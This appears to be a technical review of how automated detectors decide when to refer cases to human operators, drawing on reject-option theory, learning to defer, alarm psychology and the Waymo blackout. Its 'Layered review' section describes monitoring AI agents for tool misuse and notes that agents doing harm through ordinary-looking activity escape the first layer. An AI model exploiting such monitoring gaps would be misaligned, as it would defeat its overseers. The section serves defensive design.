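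Delay can matter more than the operator's time. If a pump's seal will burst within two minutes, a five-minute review is too slow. The system should stop the pump first and send the flag to the operator afterwards, so that the operator can decide whether to restart it. This requires an automatic action that is safe to leave in place until the operator is free. Stopping a spare pump for an hour meets that requirement, but stopping a car in a traffic lane does not, because the car blocks the road.

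### Chow's reject option

Engineers worked out a version of this rule for machines that read characters and can decline to name one they are unsure of. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and how the error rate changes with the rejection rate. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. If every error costs 1 and every rejection costs d, the rule is

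reject if 1 − max P(y|x) > d

where P(y|x) is the probability of category y given the input x. This is the pump rule with an operator who is always right (q = 1), with p as the chance that the machine's answer is wrong and d = c/L. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine refers every input whose top probability is below 90%.

Chow's rule needs both costs in the same units, which is awkward when one is a nurse's time and the other is a missed cardiac arrest. In 2005, Pietraszek proposed instead setting the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the machine answers, then letting it answer as many as possible within that limit. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each category.

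### Combining unfamiliarity with the chance of error

Engineers cannot use a novelty score as p in the cost rule. Only about one in 2,600 healthy readings is at least as extreme as the one from the hot but unusually still pump, but this does not mean that the chance of a fault is 2,599 in 2,600. That chance also depends on how common faults are and how often they produce such readings. Engineers can estimate it from past referrals. If operators found six faults among the last 200 flags with similar scores, p is about 3%, provided that future faults resemble past ones.

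A system that classifies its inputs has a further reason to refer some of them, because it can misjudge a familiar input. The plant's thermal-image classifier may be unsure whether a blurred picture shows a leaking seal or a worn bearing. It may also be confident that a compressor is a healthy pump. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that covers both cases:

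reject if r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × [π ÷ (1 − π)] × g(x) > ε₁

Here r(x) is the expected loss from a wrong answer if the input is normal, g(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of normal ones, and π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The loss is ε₁ for rejecting a normal input, ε₂ for answering an unfamiliar one, and ε₃ for rejecting an unfamiliar one. The rule compares the expected loss from answering with the expected loss from rejecting, after dividing both by the density of normal inputs.

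Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar, ε₁ is 0.1, and ε₂ − ε₃ is 1.

| Image | r(x) | g(x) | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a healthy pump | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Answer |
| Blurred picture of a known fault | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Refer |
| Compressor that resembles a healthy pump | 0.02 | 50 | 0.53 | Refer |

A rule based only on the chance of error would miss the compressor, and one based only on unfamiliarity would miss the blurred picture. If no inputs are unfamiliar, π is zero and the combined rule reduces to Chow's rule.

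Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reach a rule of the same form for a system that may reject only a fixed share of its inputs. They also show why the classifier's confidence is not enough to decide which inputs to reject. Suppose a classifier is trained on three pump conditions, but pumps can also develop a fourth. In one image, the new condition has a probability of 1% and each known condition 33%. In another, the new condition has a probability of 97% and each known condition 1%. The classifier gives each known condition a probability of one third in both images, so no threshold on its top probability can separate the two.

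Estimating g(x) is difficult because it requires information about unfamiliar inputs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues to the combined problem, showing that no algorithm that learns from normal data alone can approach the best rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. The paper's own method, POSCOD, uses both normal data and an unlabelled record of inputs from the working system, some of them unfamiliar. It trains a classifier to tell this mixture from normal data, then corrects for the normal inputs in the mixture.

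They tested POSCOD on ImageNet photographs. The figures below are averages, over all thresholds, of a score that gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted normal images and the share of unfamiliar images that were accepted. Lower scores are better.

| Unfamiliar images | Top probability | Unfamiliarity ratio alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (similar categories) | 17.5% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
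| NINCO (new categories) | 13.6% | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Textures | 12.2% | 13.2% | 4.4% |

In this test, half of the mixture was unfamiliar images of the same kind as those in the test set. This made the test easier, since Lee and Kang found that much of what a detector learns from one unfamiliar set fails to carry over to others. Narasimhan and colleagues similarly found that when the unfamiliar images in the mixture differed from those in the test, versions of their method that used only normal data often did better than the one that learned from the mixture. With ImageNet and only normal data, their best version beat the other methods on five of eight unfamiliar sets but did worse than top probability alone on the other three, where its novelty score was weak.

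Engineers at a plant with ten faulty readings in 144,000 would find the ratio much harder to estimate than these researchers did. They could still combine an ordinary novelty score with the classifier's uncertainty, and adjust the weight given to each as operators report what they find.

### Limited capacity

The cost rule applies to each flag separately, but reviewing one flag delays the others. When time is short, the system should rank flags by expected benefit per minute of review. Suppose one flag takes 30 minutes to review and has an expected benefit of $900, while six others take five minutes each and have an expected benefit of $300 each. Reviewing those six also takes 30 minutes, but has a total expected benefit of $1,800.

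Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a related result for people and programs that can each take only a fixed share of the tasks. The best policy gives each task to the agent a with the highest value of

μ_a(x) − λ_a

where μ_a(x) is the agent's expected accuracy on the task and λ_a is a "shadow price", which is higher for agents whose time is scarce. With one operator and one program, the operator should get the cases where human review improves accuracy the most, and these may not be the hardest ones. If the program is right 50% of the time on one case and the operator 55%, review adds only five points. On an easier case where the program is right 80% of the time and the operator 99%, it adds 19.

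Even an operator with enough time overall will sometimes have a queue. The plant's 153 flags a day, at exactly five minutes each, take up 765 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 53%. If flags arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = uS ÷ [2(1 − u)]

where u is the share of time the operator is busy and S is the length of a review.

| Flags a day | Operator's time in use | Average wait |
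|---|---|---|
| 153 | 53% | 2.8 minutes |
| 230 | 80% | 9.9 minutes |
| 280 | 97% | 88 minutes |

At 288 flags a day the operator has no spare time, and above that number the queue keeps growing. Waits are longer when reviews vary in length. Lowering the threshold to catch a few more faults may therefore delay the response to all of them.

#### Many flags with one cause

The formula assumes that flags arrive independently, but a brief dip in the power supply could make all 100 pumps look unfamiliar in the same minute. At five minutes per pump, the operator would reach the last one after 8 hours and 15 minutes. Ordinary flags would keep arriving, so the operator would need nearly 18 hours to clear the whole queue.

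The timing shows that the flags are related. If each healthy pump independently raised a false flag in one minute out of 1,000, five or more pumps would do so in the same minute about once in 27 years. The system can therefore send the operator a single referral that lists all the affected pumps and suggests a shared cause. If the power dip damaged one of the pumps, grouping could hide it, so the system should keep scoring each pump against the others and separately refer any that behaves differently from the group or fails to recover with it.

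### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each review, regardless of how well the reviewer will do. In 2018 Madras and colleagues criticised this omission and proposed learning to defer, in which a program learns which cases to hand to a person based on both its own errors and the person's. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) extends this approach to include the waiting time that referrals create.

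The setting is a social media platform that removes harmful posts. In the spring of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. For each new post, the algorithm decides whether to keep it up and whether to send it to a person. It also chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The algorithm has access only to the post's type, such as whether it contains a sensitive word, while a reviewer can see how harmful that particular post is.

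#### The loss from not reviewing

Without a review, the algorithm has to treat all posts of a type alike. It compares the average harm from keeping them with the average loss from removing harmless ones, and chooses the action with the smaller loss. A review could avoid this remaining loss. If the loss is r per period and the post stays in view for ℓ periods, the total is rℓ.

Consider two types of post, with harm and value in the same units:

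| Type | Posts | Average harm | Loss if all kept | Loss if all removed | Loss a review could avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half do harm of 1, half have a value of 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | A fifth do harm of 10, the rest have a value of 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Many platforms send a post to reviewers if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a platform would review type A posts and automatically remove type B posts, although reviewing type B would avoid a larger loss.

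#### The cost of congestion

Each post that enters the queue delays later ones. The algorithm estimates this cost by Q, the number of posts of the same type that are already waiting, and sends the new post for review if

βrℓ > Q

where β is a weight that puts the two quantities on a common scale. If βrℓ is 4.5, the algorithm refers the post when four others are waiting but not when five are. The standard for referral thus rises when reviewers are busy and falls when they are free. Fixed thresholds cannot adjust in this way. They fill the queue during a surge and leave reviewers idle in quiet periods, when reviewers could have checked posts slightly outside the thresholds. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm chooses from the type with the most waiting posts, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

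#### The value of a label

This section has so far treated the typical harm of each type of post as known. In practice the algorithm has to estimate it from reviewers' decisions, and it gets no decision on a post it never refers. If a few early examples lead it to wrongly classify a type as harmful, it may keep removing such posts without referring any, so the mistake is not corrected. One more review can improve decisions on every later post of that type.

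A common remedy is to assume that a review will be as useful as the uncertainty allows. Lykouris and Weng show that this is not enough, because it counts only the benefit to the current post. Their algorithm also refers a post when a wrong estimate for its type could be harmful, and moves that post to the front of the queue. Only one post at a time can have this priority, so learning cannot use up the reviewers' time. Labels for a new type of post are useful because the algorithm has little information about it.

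#### How much the method gains

If a platform relies entirely on the program or sends every post to reviewers, its average loss above the best achievable can grow in proportion to the longest time posts stay in view. With the congestion rule, this excess loss grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay in view 100 times longer, the bound rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. In simulations, the rule also did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion.

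These results assume that reviewers always judge a post correctly. The model also bases referrals on the loss a review could avoid, not on a novelty score. A plant could use the same rule with p × L × q as the benefit of a review, but its engineers would have to estimate q and allow for the operator's errors when learning from past decisions.

### Reviewers who differ and tire

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, study a team of fraud analysts with different strengths and limited time. Their system, DeCCaF, works in three stages:

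1. A classifier estimates the probability that each transaction is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. It can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each case, as is usual in practice.
3. An optimiser assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors, without exceeding any analyst's limit.

Assigning cases as a batch matters because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each can take one case. Giving case 1 to Ana, who is better at it, leaves case 2 to Ben and yields 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases yields 1.8.

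In tests with financial fraud alerts and different teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than the other methods in many scenarios and about as well in the rest. The researchers used simulated analysts because they had no large public data set with decisions from several people. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

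They also warn against training a classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep. Such a classifier would do worse on the cases it would normally pass on, and it would have to decide some of those itself when analysts were absent or referrals surged.

Analysts' accuracy can also change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 was typical. Their system, FALCON, takes into account the current case and how many cases the person has already handled. It learns by trial and error to maximise the combined accuracy of person and program, while keeping the share of cases sent to the person within set limits.

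In one of the simulated fatigue curves, a person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a short warm-up and then declines towards 70%. After the warm-up, each referral makes the person less accurate on later cases, so the system may handle a moderately hard case itself to save the person for a harder one. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods when each sent the same share of cases to the person. It also worked with fatigue patterns it had not been trained on.

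The fatigue curves are based on psychological research, but the tests used simulated operators. A simulated operator's chance of error depends only on workload, so hard images cause no more mistakes than easy ones, and short breaks do not restore accuracy. The results show that a system can exploit a known pattern of fatigue, but not how large the benefit would be with real operators, whose attention also changes for other reasons.

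### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Alphabet's Waymo operates driverless taxis. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* explains that Waymo employs "fleet response" staff who answer questions from the cars in particular situations.

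According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally ask a person to confirm its choice. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Confirmation requests spiked, and staff fell behind. Their slow responses sometimes added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

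City officials described more serious effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and one response took almost an hour.

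Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Service resumed a day later. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and said they had worked during smaller outages. Its main fix was an update that gives all cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. By March it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and created a triage system for operational problems.

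Waymo does not call the trigger for these requests a novelty detector. Its engineers had foreseen dark traffic signals and given the cars instructions for them, but an unusual number of cars met them at once. The case is therefore evidence about the capacity to handle referrals, but little evidence of how well a system can recognise unfamiliar events.

The power cut was like the dip that affects all 100 pumps at once. If 1,500 cars requested help at the same time and each request took a minute to answer, a team of 50 would need half an hour to answer them all. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the real delay, because the company declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. It also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

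A shortage of staff may not have been the only cause of delay. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that the company might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests that exceeded its capacity, which could make delays keep growing. Some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. A queue that treats each request separately would then put them in the wrong order.

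Waymo's update addresses the shared cause by giving all its cars information that staff would otherwise have to provide one car at a time. It may not help in a different citywide emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for rules that ensure backup remote staff are available in a catastrophic failure. Both said companies should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

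### Layered review

Another way to save operators' time is to put a cheap automatic check in front of a more expensive one. Google uses this arrangement to monitor AI agents. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* described the product in September 2026, when it was available only as a private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers:

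1. Fast statistical and machine-learning models look for sessions with unusual activity.
2. A language model examines the flagged sessions, judges whether they are a threat and explains why.
3. Where a case needs closer study, a further analysis examines individual uses of tools and their settings.

The system sends its findings, with a severity level and recommended actions, to a security console where staff can triage them alongside other alerts. In one example from Google, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has copied the whole catalogue. No single call breaks a rule, but the statistical layer flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the language model identifies systematic copying. The finding is rated critical, with a stated probability of 95%.

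An engineer could use that 95% in the cost rule only after checking that about 95 in 100 such findings are correct. Google's documentation gives no accuracy figures.

Layers reduce work at the cost of some detection. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and the layers perform as follows:

| Stage | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 99,980 |
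| After a statistical pass that keeps 90% of harmful and 2% of harmless sessions | 18 | 2,000 |
| After a language model that keeps 80% of harmful and 5% of harmless sessions | 14.4 | 100 |

The language model reads about 2,000 sessions instead of 100,000, and staff see about 114. About 13% of those are harmful, compared with 0.02% of all sessions. But the two layers together detect only 72% of harmful sessions, and no improvement to the language model could raise that figure above 90%, because the model never receives sessions in which an agent does harm through ordinary-looking activity.

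The review also takes place outside the agent's live operation, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the harmful action may be over before the finding arrives. Developers can program an application to check the findings and block later tool calls when severity and probability pass set limits. The cost rule applies to this automatic action, so it is worthwhile only when a false block does little enough harm.

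Public evidence that layered review works is thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small test on artificial network traffic records. It compared two statistical detectors, one of them an isolation forest, with a language model that could look up background notes. The language model had a high detection rate and a better balance between detection and precision. In one case it attributed heavy traffic to a scheduled backup because the traffic followed a regular pattern. The test suggests that a language model can dismiss some harmless oddities. However, the statistical detectors and the language model examined the same traffic, so the test did not measure how many attacks a statistical detector would have filtered out before they reached the language model.

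Only 3.4% of the flagged agent sessions in Snowflake's review were confirmed detections, which suggests that many false flags can remain after a language model has judged the content. A company could test its own layers by also sending people a small random sample of the sessions that each layer dismissed. With 20 harmful sessions in 100,000, a random sample would have to be very large to find many of them. Planting known attacks in the traffic would give a quicker estimate of the detection rate, but only for those kinds of attack.

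## How operators respond to flags

The operator's chance of recognising an event that matters, q, depends on their experience with the system, although the cost rule for referrals treats it as fixed. An operator who has checked many false flags may be slower to look at the next one. After seeing the system miss a fault, an operator may keep watching the pumps even when no flag appears.

### Compliance and reliance

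In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer called these two responses compliance and reliance. Compliance is an operator's tendency to act when the system raises an alarm. Reliance is the tendency to assume that all is well when the system is silent. At the pump plant, a compliant operator inspects a flagged pump at once, and a reliant one does other work until a flag arrives.

Meyer's analysis implied that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain why in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*. False alarms lower the system's precision, which a rational operator needs to know after an alarm. Misses lower its negative predictive value (the share of unflagged events that do not matter), which the operator needs to know when there is no alarm.

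At the pump plant, about 6% of flags are true and almost no unflagged readings involve a fault. An operator who followed Meyer's analysis would hardly ever look at an unflagged pump, and would check the flagged ones only because a missed fault is so expensive.

### An experiment with false alarms and misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction on 32 students. They published the work as a journal article in 2007. Each student had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a dial, and press a key if the dial's value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the dial hard to read. After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the dial went out of range in half of them.

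One group of students had no help. The other three groups each had an aid that spoke a warning when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

The researchers measured how well students told failures from normal trials by their sensitivity:

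d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who detects 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Student's d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
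| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

As Meyer's analysis implied, students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid, but tracked the target less well. The misses had therefore not reduced their compliance, and their tracking was presumably worse because they were also watching the dial.

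False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid. They also tracked worse before any alert had sounded, although their aid never missed a failure and so they had no need to watch the dial. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures, but this difference was not statistically significant. The report gives averages of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without an aid, yet describes the perfect aid as better, so these two figures are probably swapped.

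The students agreed with 93% of the true alarms but also with 35% of the false ones, apparently after checking a dial that was hard to read. Overall, they reported a failure in about 30% of normal trials, which accounts for most of their low d′.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms reduced reliance. Frequent sounds may have distracted the students. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have damaged trust in the aid as a whole. Or students may have looked at the dial early to prepare for the next alert. The researchers doubt this last explanation because responses were slower, but it deserves more weight than they give it, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and students could expect an alert in nearly every trial.

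An aid that sounds in 80% of normal trials is also an extreme case. Still, 56% of its alarms were correct, because half the trials contained a failure. If only one trial in 1,000 contained a failure, about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

### False alarms and trust in silence

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the asymmetry in earlier experiments arose because each aid made only one kind of error. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred pictures, with a red or green cue before each one. Every cueing system in their experiment made both kinds of error, and students learned after each picture whether they had been right.

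When the researchers varied how often green cues were correct, from 75% to 95%, students' compliance with red cues did not change, but varying the precision of red cues over the same range did change reliance on green cues. At 75% precision, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though 90% of them were correct. The cues and feedback made both kinds of error equally visible, so this difference cannot simply be due to false alarms being easier to see. People may instead fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so that any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves.

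The students would have scored better by obeying the cues without looking at the pictures. With the more accurate systems, following every cue would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students reached 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second.

Researchers disagree about whether compliance and reliance are two types of trust. The journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), concludes that they are separate but related forms of it. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* rejects the idea of two types. It found that trust explained the link between false alarms and compliance, but probably not the link between misses and reliance. People might respond to misses by watching more closely, regardless of how much they trust the system.

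### Delay, checking and habit

Eye movements show how operators spend the lost time. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone while searching for ground targets and watching gauges for failures. Each pilot faced ten failures. An aid prone to false alarms made three false alarms and one miss, and an aid prone to misses made three misses and one false alarm.

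| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of time on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

The delay starts at the failure for pilots with no aid and at the alert for the others. Busy pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots who had no alert. They then took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with the perfect aid. Every group detected every failure in quiet periods, so the harm from false alarms came when pilots had other tasks. Pilots knew in advance which error to expect, which may explain part of the effect.

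Operators often check an alarm when checking is easy. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students give up two points to look again at a blurred picture, when a correct answer earned ten. The researchers told some students that the task was cancer screening and others that it was sorting tissue. When the system was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version often rechecked the picture whether or not the system had reported a target, while those in the tissue version rechecked much less. When the system was prone to misses, students in both versions rechecked mainly when it had reported no target.

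*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from many experiments. People followed more alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms were correct (higher precision), and accepted more silences without checking when a larger share of silences were correct (higher negative predictive value). They checked more when either value was low.

Averages can hide how individuals behave. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid for spotting people in photographs while they did a tracking task. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the average rate of obeying alarms without checking them rose from 29% to 54%, as if the students were gradually adjusting to the aid's precision. But by the last quarter, 31 of the 41 were at an extreme. About half of these obeyed more than 90% of alarms unchecked, and the rest obeyed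 fewer than 10%. Schuler and Yang describe the low group as discarding the aid, but the measure cannot establish this, because a student who verified every alarm would also score zero.

Both habits can be sensible. The students' tracking scores rose by nearly a third and their detection scores hardly changed, so those who stopped checking probably lost little. At the pump plant, an operator who stopped checking would either shut down 144 healthy pumps a day or ignore nine true flags.

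### When an aid is worse than no aid

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which people do better without an automated aid. Reliability here means the share of the system's judgements that are correct, including those where it raised no alarm. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

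Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies and gave the line

benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

with the benefit in standard deviations of performance. An aid with 80% reliability would improve performance by about one standard deviation, and one with 60% would reduce it by 0.4. The line crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation.

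Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and tested people who used the aid while doing other work. One was the 2007 article on the students with the dial. Without these two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossover point. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence for a general rule, although it fits the finding that false alarms do most harm to busy people.

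Reliability is also misleading when events are rare, because it counts every case where the system correctly raises no flag. The pump plant's detector classifies about 99.9% of readings correctly. Without those cases, it is right in 9 out of 154, or about 6%. The FAA team had the same problem with Conflict Probe, which warns controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Conflict Probe passed the 65% test when the team included a large set of cases where it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they included none.

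They also found no reliable link between precision and benefit. In one visual search study they reviewed, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, but the aid improved performance by one to two standard deviations. The searchers had no other task, so they had time to check the alerts.

A lower threshold can even help busy operators. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots track a target while watching a small map for aircraft on a collision course. The alerts made as many false alarms as misses in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second. The pilots' sensitivity (d′) was 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second, and their tracking was also better in the second. The alerts were only slightly more accurate in the second experiment, and the researchers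 could not fully explain so large a gain. Each experiment used a different group of 12 pilots, which makes the comparison less secure.

About 70% of the alerts in that second experiment were true. The researchers warn against applying the result to systems where events are so rare that precision falls well below 50%, as it does at the pump plant.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers use radar software that warns them when aircraft are too close to each other or to the ground, and many of the warnings are false. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) collected records of these alerts from FAA facilities. Controllers did not respond to most of the alerts in the study, and many of the alerts were very brief.

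An air traffic controller who does not respond to an alert may have already acted before it sounded, for example by telling one pilot to climb, and have nothing more to do. The lack of response can look like the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms, even when the controller has not ignored the alert. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes unjustified alarms from nuisance alarms, which are correct under the system's rules but continue because the software has not recognised the controller's solution.

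Investigators had partly blamed the cry wolf effect for some collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked at whether controllers with more false alerts responded less, or later, to true ones. They found little sign that false alerts had made controllers ignore true ones.

The most plausible reason for the difference from the laboratory is that controllers could check an alert more easily than the students could. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar as their main task, so they often know about a conflict before the alert and can judge it quickly. The students had to leave one task to read a difficult dial in another part of the screen. All the studies behind the 70% figure gave people access to the raw data, so access alone is not enough, and the data must also be quick to read. However, controllers also differ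 from students in training and in what they stand to lose, and field records cannot separate these causes.

At the pump plant, the operator could check a flag faster if the screen showed the pump's recent temperature and vibration beside those of neighbouring pumps. A flag that the operator has to walk across the site to check is more like the students' dial.

### Rare targets and planted tests

Failures were common in all these experiments, but people search differently when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence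 before they report a target.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses were slips of the hand. When their volunteers could correct a hasty answer, the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared. But experts who have time to think also miss more targets when they are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same X-rays in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

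A novelty detector reduces this problem for the events it flags. Faults make up one in 14,400 of the plant's readings but about one in 17 of the detector's flags, so the operator finds one fairly often. The effect is also another reason to doubt that a person watching the screens would catch an event the detector misses.

Airport security staff face much rarer targets. Many X-ray machines therefore add pictures of weapons to images of real bags, then display a message that the item was a test. This makes targets more common, gives screeners prompt feedback and measures how many they find. The pump plant could do the same with recordings of past faults. Fifteen test flags a day would raise the share of flags that show a fault from 6% to 14% and cost $600 a day, at $40 a review.

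Rarity mainly changes how willing people are to report a target, so planted faults that make operators more willing to report will also lead them to stop more healthy pumps. Planted faults are also ones that somebody has already seen, so an operator's score on them may not reflect how well that person would recognise a new fault.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm indicates how likely it is to be true. In the experiment in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 50% of the least accurate aid's "danger" messages were true when it could give only "danger" or "safe". When it could also give "warning" or "possible safe", 69% of its "danger" messages were true, compared with 41% of its "warning" messages. An operator with little time could check the "danger" messages first.

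Graded alarms do not reliably improve people's decisions. Zhou had students look for weapons in 100 bag images with each type of alarm, graded and simple, using an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 70% and 80%, their performance did not differ significantly between the two types. At 90%, they did significantly worse with the graded alarm. Their d′ was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone.

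Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems, but the performance results do not support this. Neither do the trust ratings, which did not differ significantly at the lower reliability levels. Each reliability level had only six students, and 30% of the bags contained a weapon. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which could make the results look better than they were. Zhou recruited 21 people, excluded one and reports 18 sets of data, but does not explain what happened to the other two.

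Earlier evidence is mixed too. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a middle level of alert, and in their first experiment the extra level made tracking slightly worse. They cite a 1988 experiment in which graded alarms did help people whose other task was difficult. Schuler found that people who were told how often the aid was right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who learned it from experience. Telling operators once how often alarms are right takes little effort, so a plant could do this even if it kept simple alarms.

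### Explanations

A novelty score doesn't show the operator where to look. For the hot but unusually still pump, a more useful flag would show its vibration, 2.5 millimetres per second, next to the normal level for pumps at 63 degrees, about 3.6. The operator could then start with the vibration sensor, which might shorten a ten-minute check to two minutes.

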